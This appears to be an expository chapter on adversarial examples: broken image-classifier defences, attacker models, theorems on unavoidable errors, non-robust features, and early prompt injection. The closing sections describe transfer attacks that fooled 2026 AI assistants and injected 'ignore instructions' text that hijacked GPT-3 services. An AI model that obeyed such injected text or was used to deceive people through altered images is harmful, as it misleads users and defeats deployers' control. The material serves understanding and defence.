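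Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found a common reason for such mistakes. They examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, whose designers claimed they would withstand an attacker with full knowledge. Seven made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues overcame six of these completely and the seventh partly.

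A defence can spoil the gradient in several ways. If it contains a step that jumps between values, there is no slope to follow, so the attacker replaces the step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If the defence alters each picture at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If it passes the picture through a very long chain of calculations, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control, so the attacker rewrites the problem to avoid the chain.

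The effect on the designers' claims was large. The table gives the share of pictures classified correctly under attack, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs:

| Defence | Pictures | Designers' own attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser pixel encoding plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Cleaning each picture with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Rebuilding or compressing the picture (best version) | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
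| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |

The designers of the resizing defence had considered an attack that would work across many of the defence's random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Goodfellow co-designed the pixel encoding to act on the linear explanation. It turned each pixel's value into a row of ones and zeros, which was meant to break up the network's linearity. In practice it mainly broke the gradient that attackers used, and combining it with adversarial training proved less robust than adversarial training alone.

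Adversarial training survived, as did a variant whose designers had made weaker claims. Athalye and colleagues did not test two defences with mathematical proofs and one that assumed a less informed attacker. They also listed symptoms of a faulty test. For instance, an attacker with no limit on the size of the change can replace the whole picture, so accuracy should fall to zero. If it doesn't, the attack isn't working properly.

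Researchers responded by changing how they tested defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no defence papers in 2017 used attacks designed for the defence being tested. A third did by 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked 13 recent defences from the main machine learning conferences. They reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the claimed level and found that most added no robustness.

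None of this required new attack techniques. Many designers had tested their defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting the attack. Others had made their attack so complicated that it worked badly. In several cases, adding a new defence to adversarial training made the model less robust than adversarial training alone, because the designers had trained against a weak attack. Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the designers before publication, and every team agreed that the attacks worked except one, which did not reply.

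Together, the three studies overturned claims about 30 defences. That count can't show how often defences fail in general, because Tramèr and colleagues picked theirs to illustrate different ideas. But they fixed the list in advance and reported every result, and reviewers at competitive conferences had accepted all 13 papers. Someone reading a new defence paper in 2020 had good reason to doubt its headline figure, even if the paper included a test against a tailored attack.

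This resembled the patching cycle of the spam years, except that the opponents were other researchers. The designers worked within the bug framing and looked for a component that would remove the flaw without changing the rest of the model. Adversarial training fits the statistical framing better. It lowered the error rate under a stated attack, and although many errors remained, the improvement held up when others tested it.

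### Why the attacker must know the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Athalye and colleagues add the condition that the attacker designs it after the defender has settled every detail. If the defender changes anything in response, the test starts again.

Carlini and colleagues trace the rule to Kerckhoffs's principle, described earlier, and to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, which they cite for the open design of security mechanisms. They allow part of a defended model to be secret if that part is easy to replace, like a cryptographic key, and if nobody can work it out by using the system. Fresh random numbers for each picture meet both conditions, but a fixed set of numbers added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find the numbers by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

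The rule also makes practical sense because hiding a model gives little protection. Carlini and Wagner tested attackers who knew what kind of detector they faced but had no access to it. These attackers trained their own copy on different data and attacked that. Against the detector that switched units off at random, 90% of the resulting MNIST pictures also fooled the real system. Making the changes about 15% larger raised this to 98%.

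The analogy with cryptography is limited because a cryptographer who reveals everything else still has a secret key, and most image classifiers have nothing comparable. Mądry and colleagues borrowed another idea from cryptography by assuming that the attacker has limited computing power. Their attacker could use only gradients. They acknowledged that researchers understood the difficulty of these machine learning problems much less well than that of cryptographic problems.

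The rule makes testing harder. A researcher needs only one successful attack to show that a defence fails, but the defence's designer has to argue that no attack can succeed. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate this testing, because no single method would have beaten all 13 defences. Researchers later applied the same rule to defences for language models.

One objection is that a defence may be useful even if it fails this test. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that its usefulness depends on who moves first. If attackers settle on a method and the defender can respond, a detector trained on their pictures may work well until they change tactics, as spam filters did. Some of the broken detectors might have been useful in this reactive role. Their designers hadn't said which role they had in mind, and Gilmer and colleagues thought more clarity might have avoided some of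 the cycle.

### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues had a more basic complaint. More than fifty papers on defences used essentially the same rules, in which an attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. To find out who would attack under these rules, they sorted attackers by what they are free to submit, and looked for a realistic scenario for each kind:

| What the attacker may submit | Scenario |
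|---|---|
| **Indistinguishable perturbation**: a given input with changes that no person can detect | None that they found compelling |
| **Content-preserving perturbation**: a given input with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| **Non-suspicious input**: anything that looks genuine to a person | Getting a banned person past face-recognition cameras while guards watch |
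| **Content-constrained input**: anything that carries a particular payload | Spam and malware |
| **Unconstrained input**: anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

In the boxing example, people watching a pirated match will put up with cropping or an added border, so the pirate has no reason to keep the changes invisible. At the guarded entrance, the attackers can choose which of their banned members to send and how to disguise them, so they have no fixed starting point, like the person who wrote the email to ChatGPT.

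The attack scenarios that defence papers did mention were unconvincing. In one, an attacker alters a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. But a person may review the photograph and the driver can challenge a wrong ticket, so someone avoiding fines would do better to make the plate unreadable. In another, an attacker alters a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount. The bank would reverse the payment even sooner if its photograph of the cheque showed a different amount from the one it paid. Gilmer and colleagues could find no specific security concern that matched the usual rules.

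They also doubted that a limit on pixel changes measures what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet counts as a large change for most pictures. To show what the limit leaves out, they attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained, which nobody had yet broken under the original rules. They ignored the limit and changed only the background around each digit, leaving the digit readable, and accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked, typically within six attempts and without any knowledge of the network.

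Their advice leaned towards the design framing. Makers of self-driving cars must already handle signs that have blown over or were never put up, so the car must stay safe when its sign recognition fails. A voice assistant can alert its owner whenever it receives a command, which makes a hidden command harder to exploit. For classifiers, they suggested starting from attacks on real products and testing against kinds of alteration that the designers had deliberately left out of training.

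### What a failed test still reveals

The main reply came the following year from Carlini and colleagues, a group that included both Mądry and Goodfellow. They argued, as mentioned earlier, that a model that fails under the simple limits will almost certainly fail against freer attackers too. The pirate streaming a boxing match can make invisible changes but also has many cruder options, so a detector that fails against invisible changes alone will also fail against the pirate.

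This holds only if the real attacker can do everything the mathematical one can. Someone with a can of paint cannot set each pixel in a car's camera, and may know nothing about the model. Compared with that person's attack, the usual test is harder on a defence in some respects and easier in others, so failing it proves less. Passing it may prove little even against an attacker who controls every pixel, as the background attack on the MNIST network showed. The test is therefore better at exposing weak defences than at certifying strong ones, and researchers between 2017 and 2020 used it mostly to expose weak ones.

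Carlini and colleagues list two reasons besides security to study small changes. Searching for the worst case can reveal failures that random testing would miss, and the gap between people and machines on altered pictures measures how far machine vision falls short of human vision. Gilmer and colleagues accepted such motives and encouraged researchers to state them instead of claiming to improve security. They wrote that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended the small-change problem as a toy problem that was easy to measure, and had hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones. By 2018 the best solutions trained models directly on the toy problem, and they did not seem to carry over.

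### Old attacks on current models

In 2026 the most capable image classifiers are part of general AI assistants that answer questions about pictures. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, attacked several of them, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. Because they had no access to the assistants' internal workings, they designed their image changes on publicly available models, using PGD, the attack that Mądry's group had trained against in 2017. They relied on the finding by Szegedy and colleagues that changes designed to fool one model can also fool others.

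In hundreds of attempts, the attacks made six assistants misidentify people or accept forbidden images between 22% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the task. These figures are not comparable with the 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, because the tasks differ and the attacker needs a particular wrong answer. They probably understate the danger, since a real attacker can test pictures privately and publish only those that work. Zhang and colleagues describe robustness to altered images as "largely unsolved". In 2026, theorists were still studying whether anyone can solve it, in work such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*.

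Zhang and colleagues also describe a use for invisible changes, something Gilmer and colleagues had looked for but not found. People now ask assistants to check pictures, and they assume that the assistant is responding to the picture on their screen. In one demonstration, the picture showed a headline about the death of a famous billionaire, altered so that Grok processed it as a photograph of Elon Musk. Users could have noticed the trick if the alteration had been visible. Asked "who is it?", Grok answered "Elon Musk". Grok was reporting what it had processed, but beside the headline its answer appeared to confirm a false report of Musk's death.

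This attacker still has more freedom than the usual rules allow, because they choose the picture and readers have no original to compare it with. The result only has to look ordinary, which makes it closer to what the 2018 paper calls a non-suspicious input than to an indistinguishable one. But small changes are a practical way to produce such a picture, and the objection that no real attacker would need them is now much weaker.

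Training an assistant to refuse harmful requests does not help here, because its answer is already meant to be truthful and harmless but is about the wrong picture. Zhang and colleagues recommend that, until image models are robust, companies stop presenting assistants' answers about images as authoritative.

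## Arguments that adversarial errors are unavoidable, from 2018

By 2018 so many defences had failed that theorists began to ask whether any classifier could resist small changes to its input. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, set out four possible explanations for the failures:

- No robust classifier exists.
- A robust classifier exists, but learning it takes too much training data.
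- The data would be enough, but the computation would take impossibly long.
- Researchers have not found the right algorithm yet.

If the only thing missing is the right algorithm, someone may still find a fix. Any of the other explanations would support the statistical framing, at least until someone had far more data or computing power.

### Errors close to every point

The argument that no robust classifier exists rests on a geometric fact called concentration of measure. A random point on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions has 500 coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√500, or 0.045. Each coordinate closely follows a bell curve with that standard deviation. Nearly all of the sphere's surface therefore lies close to the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north.

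Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the points wrong, and these errors form a cap around the north pole. On a bell curve, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so the cap begins at a height of 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. A typical point sits near the equator, at a height of about 0, so it is only about 0.10 from an error. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes that two random points on the sphere are typically √2 apart, or about 1.41. On a sphere in three dimensions, a 1% cap stays near the pole, about 1.27 from a point on the equator.

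A cap is also the best case for the classifier. By a theorem known as an isoperimetric inequality, a cap lies farther from the average point than any other error set of the same size, so any other arrangement brings the errors closer. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used this to prove a limit for every possible classifier on the sphere. (The paper first appeared as *Adversarial Spheres*, and shares two authors, Gilmer and Goodfellow, with the critique of defence papers described earlier.) The limit is approximately:

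average distance to the nearest error ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √n

Here n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. With one error in a million, Φ⁻¹ is 4.75 and the limit in 500 dimensions is about 0.21. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000 has only doubled the limit. Tripling the original limit would take an error rate of about 1.5 in a trillion.

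Gilmer and colleagues then trained networks to tell a sphere of radius 1 from one of radius 1.3. One network saw 50 million points during training and made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but a gradient search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. The search stayed on that sphere, so every altered point still belonged to the inner class. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples must lie outside the range of genuine data. The group also trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million adjustable numbers. In all of them, the errors were about as far away as the theorem allows.

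If real images behaved like this, a classifier could become much more robust only by making fewer ordinary errors. Detecting adversarial examples would also be hopeless, because almost every error would lie close to a correctly classified point and show no sign of tampering. That would fit Carlini and Wagner's success in evading ten detectors.

However, the theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors, and a perfect classifier is possible for this task. As Bubeck and colleagues pointed out, a program can measure how far a point is from the centre. A threshold of 1.15 separates the two spheres perfectly and resists any change smaller than 0.15. Gilmer and colleagues also obtained a perfect classifier by training a simple network whose mathematical form suited the task. The same kind of network had adversarial examples when they trained it on only a million points. Even a network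 that started out perfect developed them with further training, which lowered its average loss but raised its worst-case loss.

### From spheres to pictures

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved limits on robustness that do not assume that the classifier makes errors. They count a point as vulnerable if the classifier gives a different label to some other point within a chosen distance. If a class is spread evenly over the sphere in 500 dimensions, and the classifier assigns no more than half of the sphere to that class, then at least 95% of the points in the class are either misclassified or within 0.1 of a point with another label.

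The two groups use different definitions, as *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) notes in its review of these theorems. Gilmer and colleagues measure the distance to a real mistake, while Shafahi and colleagues measure the distance to a different answer, which might be correct if the true classes border each other there.

Pictures do not lie on a sphere. If each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, a picture with n values is a point in an n-dimensional cube. Shafahi and colleagues proved that, for a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, the share of vulnerable or already misclassified pictures is at least:

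1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

Here ε is the straight-line distance between two pictures, and U describes how tightly the class is packed at its densest point. If the class fills the cube evenly, U = 1, and 99.97% of its pictures have a differently labelled neighbour within a distance of 1. That is a small change for a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 values, because the cube's longest diagonal is then about 55.

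Real classes do not fill the cube, because most of the pictures in it look like static. Suppose instead that every value in a class's pictures stays within half of its range. U is then 2 to the power of 3,072, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18. A change that large could shift every value by a third of the full brightness range, which anyone would notice. The theorem's guarantee therefore depends on how tightly real pictures cluster, and nobody knows the true value of U.

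The guarantee for the cube also depends on how distance is measured. Most defence papers limit the change to any single pixel, and under that rule the guarantee becomes almost uninformative in high dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues showed that this weak bound cannot be tightened much, because some sets come close to matching it.

Shafahi and colleagues also tested the common belief that high resolution itself makes classifiers fragile. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness grows in step with the size of the picture. Ordinary networks became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but adversarially trained networks became more robust, as predicted, which showed that the weakness came from training. CIFAR-10 photographs were much easier to attack than enlarged digits with almost the same number of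 pixel values, which the researchers attributed to the photographs' greater variety. They called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made a different assumption. They supposed that pictures come from a smooth generative model, which takes a list of d random numbers from a bell curve and turns it into a picture. Smooth means that moving the numbers by a distance t moves the picture by at most L × t. For any classifier that assigns no class to more than half of the pictures, the share of pictures whose label changes within a distance η is at least:

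1 − √(π/2) × exp(−η² / (2L²))

Setting η to 2L gives 83%. Whether such a change is small depends on d, because a typical picture has a length of about √d after rescaling. If L is 1, the change is about 20% of the picture's length when the model takes 100 random numbers, and 2% when it takes 10,000. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two accurate classifiers will share many of these changes, which is one explanation for why attacks carry over between networks.

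### Do real images meet the assumptions?

Real networks were far more fragile than the theorems require. Fawzi and colleagues trained a generative model on CIFAR-10 and calculated that, for a quarter of the pictures, some change of at most 10% of the picture's length must alter any classifier's answer. The actual figure was 0.2% for an adversarially trained network and about 0.02% for ordinary networks, which is 50 to 500 times smaller than the calculated limit. They suspected that a tighter calculation would lower the limit, but the gap leaves a lot of room for better training.

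Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors on MNIST that contained 1% of the handwritten digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. On a sphere all directions are alike, but handwritten digits vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others, so errors can lie farther away. The researchers saw this as a reason for optimism.

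*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises another objection to the proofs, which rely on most points in a high-dimensional region being close to its edge. If natural pictures all lie near the middle of their class, the proofs do not explain why small changes fool a network.

Human vision seems to be a counterexample, since people recognise pictures accurately and hardly notice the changes that fool networks. The theorem by Fawzi and colleagues applies to every classifier, including a person. They concluded that if people are robust, the theorem's assumption must be false for natural pictures, which cannot come from a smooth generative model with very many random inputs. Bubeck and colleagues also cited people as evidence that robust classifiers exist.

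The evidence from people is incomplete, though, because nobody can calculate the gradient of a person's visual system, so people have never faced the direct attack that defeats networks. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels a computer would give to adversarial images. For most images, they picked the computer's label well above chance, which suggests that people can see some of what misleads the machines. But people can pick that label from a list without being fooled themselves, so the result does little to show that they share the weakness.

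Recent theory has strengthened the argument about networks more than the argument about images. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks, a standard design for images, have adversarial examples when their weights are random. Training cannot be the cause in that case, but the proof does not cover trained networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook account of deep learning theory, concludes that concentration of measure alone probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice. The open question is whether real data have enough structure to avoid the worst case.

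### What robustness may cost

A robust classifier may exist and still be hard to learn. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes that follow opposite patterns hidden in noise. Suppose each example is a list of 10,000 numbers. One class follows a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s, the other follows the same pattern with the signs reversed, and random noise with a standard deviation of 5 is added to every number.

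A single labelled example is enough to tell the classes apart. The learner uses it as a list of weights, multiplies each number in a new example by its weight, and adds up the results. The pattern contributes 10,000 to the total on average, while the noise contributes about 2,600 in either direction, so the sign of the total is almost always right. But the weights are mostly noise and have an average size of about 4, so an attacker who shifts each number by 0.25 against its weight changes the total by about 10,000, enough to cancel the pattern's contribution. If the learner averages 100 examples instead, most of the noise in the weights disappears, and the attacker has to shift each number by about 1, which is as large as the pattern.

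Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in the setting they studied, any learning method needs more examples to be robust than to be accurate. One example is enough for accuracy, but if an attacker can change each of an example's d values by up to a fixed amount, robustness takes roughly √d examples, ignoring a slowly growing factor. They saw signs of the same shortage of data on CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained network learned to classify its training pictures correctly under attack but classified only 47% of attacked test pictures correctly.

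The extra data need not all be labelled. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* that unlabelled examples can supply much of what is missing, because checking whether a model gives the same answer before and after a change doesn't require knowing the right answer. The structure of the data also matters. If every pixel is black or white, a classifier can round each value and erase small changes, which helps explain why MNIST proved easier to defend than CIFAR-10. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that in some simple settings, more data first widens the gap in ordinary accuracy between robust and standard models, then narrows it.

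Bubeck and colleagues doubted that a lack of data was the main obstacle to robustness. They proved that, for a broad range of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, a fairly small number of examples is enough to identify it, given unlimited computing time. They then constructed a task in which computing time is the obstacle. Each input contains a faint signal that indicates the label, so a simple linear classifier quickly learns to be accurate, but an attacker can erase that signal with a small change. A stronger signal lies in a few hidden directions, where the data look so much like ordinary noise that averages give almost no information about it.

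For this task, they proved that any method that learns only from averages over the data, as most common training methods do, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) strengthened the result by proving that a related task is computationally hard under a standard cryptographic assumption. Both results show that such tasks exist, but nobody has shown that recognising a dog is one of them. In November 2026 theorists were still studying how algorithms can learn robust classifiers, for example in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026).

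The network may also have to be much larger. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered a model with p adjustable numbers, or parameters, that fits n training examples with d values each. They measured its sensitivity by its Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change for each unit of change in the input. Leaving out smaller factors, they proved:

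sensitivity ≥ √(n × d / p)

A model needs only about n parameters to fit the n examples, but its sensitivity is then at least √d, which is 28 for a 784-pixel MNIST digit. To keep the sensitivity near 1, the model needs about n × d parameters. The proof assumes that the data concentrate as points on a sphere do, or form a mixture of such groups. It also assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the model fits the examples more closely than the noise warrants.

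Bubeck and Sellke made what they called a "highly speculative" comparison with real networks. For MNIST, which has 60,000 training digits that vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, they estimated that a robust network needs between 1 million and 10 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry's group, networks had become robust at between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated 10 billion to 100 billion, while robustly trained networks at the time had at most about a billion.

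This result implies that robustness is possible but requires a larger model, and how much larger depends on the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that without the concentration assumption, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. A large model is not necessarily robust, however. The AI assistants that researchers fooled with altered pictures in 2026 are almost certainly far larger than the image networks of 2021, but they also learn from far more data, which increases the size needed under the law.

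### Accuracy against robustness

Adversarial training had made networks less accurate on unaltered pictures. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some loss of this kind may be inevitable, even with unlimited data.

The example has two classes, +1 and −1. One feature of each input matches the class 95% of the time, and a small change cannot flip it. Many other features are each barely related to the class. Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak features, with a mean of 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging them reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the average identifies the class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.06 can turn the mean from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the average indicate the wrong class 99.9% of the time.

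A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% with or without an attack. To do better it has to trust the weak features, and Tsipras and colleagues proved that this always has a price. If ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most:

(0.95 / 0.05) × δ = 19δ

A classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy can be at most 76% accurate under attack, and one with 99% ordinary accuracy at most 19%. In experiments on real pictures, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when training examples were scarce, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when they were plentiful. This fits the theory, since a network needs many examples to learn to use weak features.

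*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in this example does not produce proper adversarial examples. Suppose an input from class +1 has a strong feature that points to −1. Once the attacker reverses the weak features, all the evidence points to −1, so −1 is the best guess a classifier can make, whereas an altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog.

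Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, looked for this kind of overlap between classes in real data. For any two CIFAR-10 training pictures of different classes, at least one pixel value differed by 0.212 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual tests allow attackers to change each value by at most 0.031. Three other image datasets were also well separated, once the researchers had removed a few duplicates and very noisy examples from two of them. If the classes really are this far apart, a classifier that assigns each picture to the nearest class is always right, and changing each pixel value by up to half the separation cannot fool it.

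Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is "not inherent". Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training, improved both kinds of accuracy for some robust methods. But their ideal classifier needs to know every picture that could belong to each class, and a training set contains only a few thousand. Their measurements make it likely that a robust classifier exists for these collections at the usual limits. They are much weaker evidence that anyone can learn one with a realistic amount of data and computing time, which Schmidt's and Bubeck's groups had questioned.

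### "Not bugs, they are features"

The weak features in that mathematical example were invented. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tried to show that real pictures contain them too. A feature here is any pattern that a network can measure. It is useful if it correlates with the right label, and robust if it remains useful after the worst permitted change to the picture. They claimed that pictures contain many features that are useful but not robust, and that people cannot see these features. By "bugs" they meant accidents such as overfitting, in which a network learns quirks of its training examples, rather than defects in a particular product.

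For their first experiment they built a training set with most of the non-robust features removed. They took an adversarially trained network and recorded how its last internal layer responded to a training picture. They then started from an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the network responded in the same way. The result, with the label of the training picture, went into the new set. A fresh network then learned from this set by ordinary training, without any attacks. As a control, they built another set in the same way from an ordinary network. The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test pictures:

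| Training set and method | Unaltered pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, ordinary training | 95.3% | 0% |
| Original pictures, adversarial training | 90.8% | 70.9% |
| Pictures rebuilt from the robust network, ordinary training | 85.4% | 21.9% |
| Pictures rebuilt from the ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0% |

Under an attack half as strong, the network trained on the robust set scored 48.2%, while a network given ordinary training on the original pictures scored 4.5%. Changing only the data produced a good part of the robustness, so ordinary training does not make networks fragile on every dataset.

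The other experiment used pictures whose labels look wrong to a person. For example, Ilyas and colleagues changed a picture of a dog slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

When they chose the false labels at random, the new network classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. They also tried giving each class its own fixed false label, so that all the dogs were labeled cats, for example. A network that learned from the visible shapes would then call real dogs cats, but the new network still classified 43.7% of the test pictures correctly. On a nine-class selection from ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with fixed ones.

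The only helpful information was in the small changes that had fooled the first network, so those changes must contain patterns that also occur in real cats. This would explain why attacks carry over between networks, since different networks learn the same patterns from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by attacks made against the original network.

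The journal *Distill* published several replies to Ilyas and colleagues in 2019. Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that fool one network but don't carry over to others, and found that a network trained on them cannot learn to classify normal pictures. At least some adversarial examples are therefore "just bugs, too", in the words of Nakkiran's title. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this and replied that their claim does not exclude other causes. As long as useful non-robust features exist, a network will rely on them unless its training discourages this.

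Gabriel Goh found that visible features leaking into the randomly labelled pictures could account for a small part of the accuracy. Leakage cannot explain the accuracy in the version with consistent false labels, because relying on visible features there would give the wrong answer.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are. It argues that if they were as informative as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations of pictures from them alone. According to *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), later experiments found that non-robust features work in ordinary training with labels but do poorly when a network learns without labels or transfers its knowledge to another task. They may therefore be shortcuts to a particular set of labels rather than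 general properties of objects. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that adversarial examples arise from how networks pack many features into fewer units.

Despite these challenges, the mislabelled-picture experiment is strong evidence that many adversarial errors come from patterns that help with the task. It supports the statistical framing in one respect, because training that rewards only accuracy doesn't discourage the use of such patterns. But Ilyas and colleagues did not argue that the errors are unavoidable. They described a simple task in which ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training produces one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. In their view, the training has to include people's own idea of which differences matter.

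### From errors to harm

Even a theorem that applied to real pictures would only limit how well a classifier can do. It would show that a misleading picture exists near the original, but not whether an attacker could find it or what would happen if they did. Shafahi and colleagues mention that finding it might take too much computation, although the defences broken in 2018 show how easily designers can take the failure of a poorly designed attack as evidence that the problem is hard.

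They also suggest letting the classifier answer "I don't know", so that it no longer has to assign a class to every point in the cube. An attacker can still alter a picture so that the classifier gives this answer. At a border gate, that may mean a short wait for an officer, but a car moving at speed can't wait for a person to check.

Suppose no face-recognition system could reduce an attacker's chance of success below 1% per attempt. A phone that allowed hundreds of attempts would probably let the attacker in, just as repeated emails would probably get past the assistant in the earlier example. If the phone asked for a passcode after five failures, the attacker's chance would be only about 5%. The theorem would apply in both cases, and the difference in harm would come from the designers' limit on attempts.

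## Prompt injection and jailbreaks, 2022 to 2023

Large language models produce text, whereas the image classifiers that theorists studied choose from a fixed list of labels. By 2022, developers were building products on text from language models. For example, a developer could make a translation service by writing a one-line instruction in English, adding whatever the user typed, and sending the combined text to OpenAI's GPT-3.

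On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside showed on Twitter how a user could override a service's instructions to GPT-3. In his example, GPT-3 was instructed to translate a text from English to French. The text contained a direction to ignore those instructions and write "Haha pwned!!" instead, and GPT-3 did so. Goodside then added a warning to the instructions that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model, but a similar attack still worked.

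The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), the software developer Simon Willison argued that the attack was a security exploit and proposed calling it prompt injection. On 15 September, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Users soon used prompt injection to make the bot reveal its instructions, threaten to overthrow the president and accuse a US senator of being a serial killer. The start-up suffered little more than embarrassment, because the bot only posted replies.

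Preamble, an AI security company, had found the flaw earlier. According to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), Preamble emailed OpenAI about the flaw on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent ideas for reducing the risk on 19 May, but did not publish its account until 22 September, ten days after Willison's post. In *5 Years of Defending AI*, the company says it had also proposed dividing the model's input into "trusted" and "untrusted" tokens. Preamble has a commercial reason to claim it was first, though it published its first email to OpenAI. Because the report was private, most developers using GPT-3 probably first heard of the attack on Twitter, four months later.

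### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next:

p(next token | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Suppose the developer's instruction takes up the first 10 tokens and the user's text the next 15. The model then calculates the probability of token 26 from all 25, and the formula has no term for who wrote which. An operating system blocks anyone without permission from opening a protected file, however they word the request. A language model has no such check, and gives the developer's words priority only to the extent that it has been trained to.

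Before a conversation reaches the model, chat products insert special markers that label each message as the developer's, the user's or the model's own. In an example for programmers, Microsoft sends the developer's message and the user's question to the model as one string, with markers between them. Include Security's *Improving LLM Security Against Prompt Injection* (2024) calls labelled messages safer than plain joined text because they give the model a chance to tell the developer's text from the user's, but it acknowledges that everything still ends up in one sequence. A careful service can stop outsiders from forging the markers, but the markers are still tokens, and the model's response to them is learned behaviour.

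That habit can be weak. Willison describes later research which found that models also infer who is speaking from the style of the text. When the researchers reworded attack text to look less like what a model associates with a particular label, average attack success in their dataset fell from 61% to 10%, even though both versions meant the same thing to a human reader.

### The comparison with SQL injection

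Willison chose the name because the attack resembled SQL injection, the web-form attack mentioned earlier. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up visitors by inserting the name they type into the command "find the user called '…'". An attacker can then type a quotation mark followed by a command to delete the list of users. The quotation mark ends the name early, and the database runs the rest as a command.

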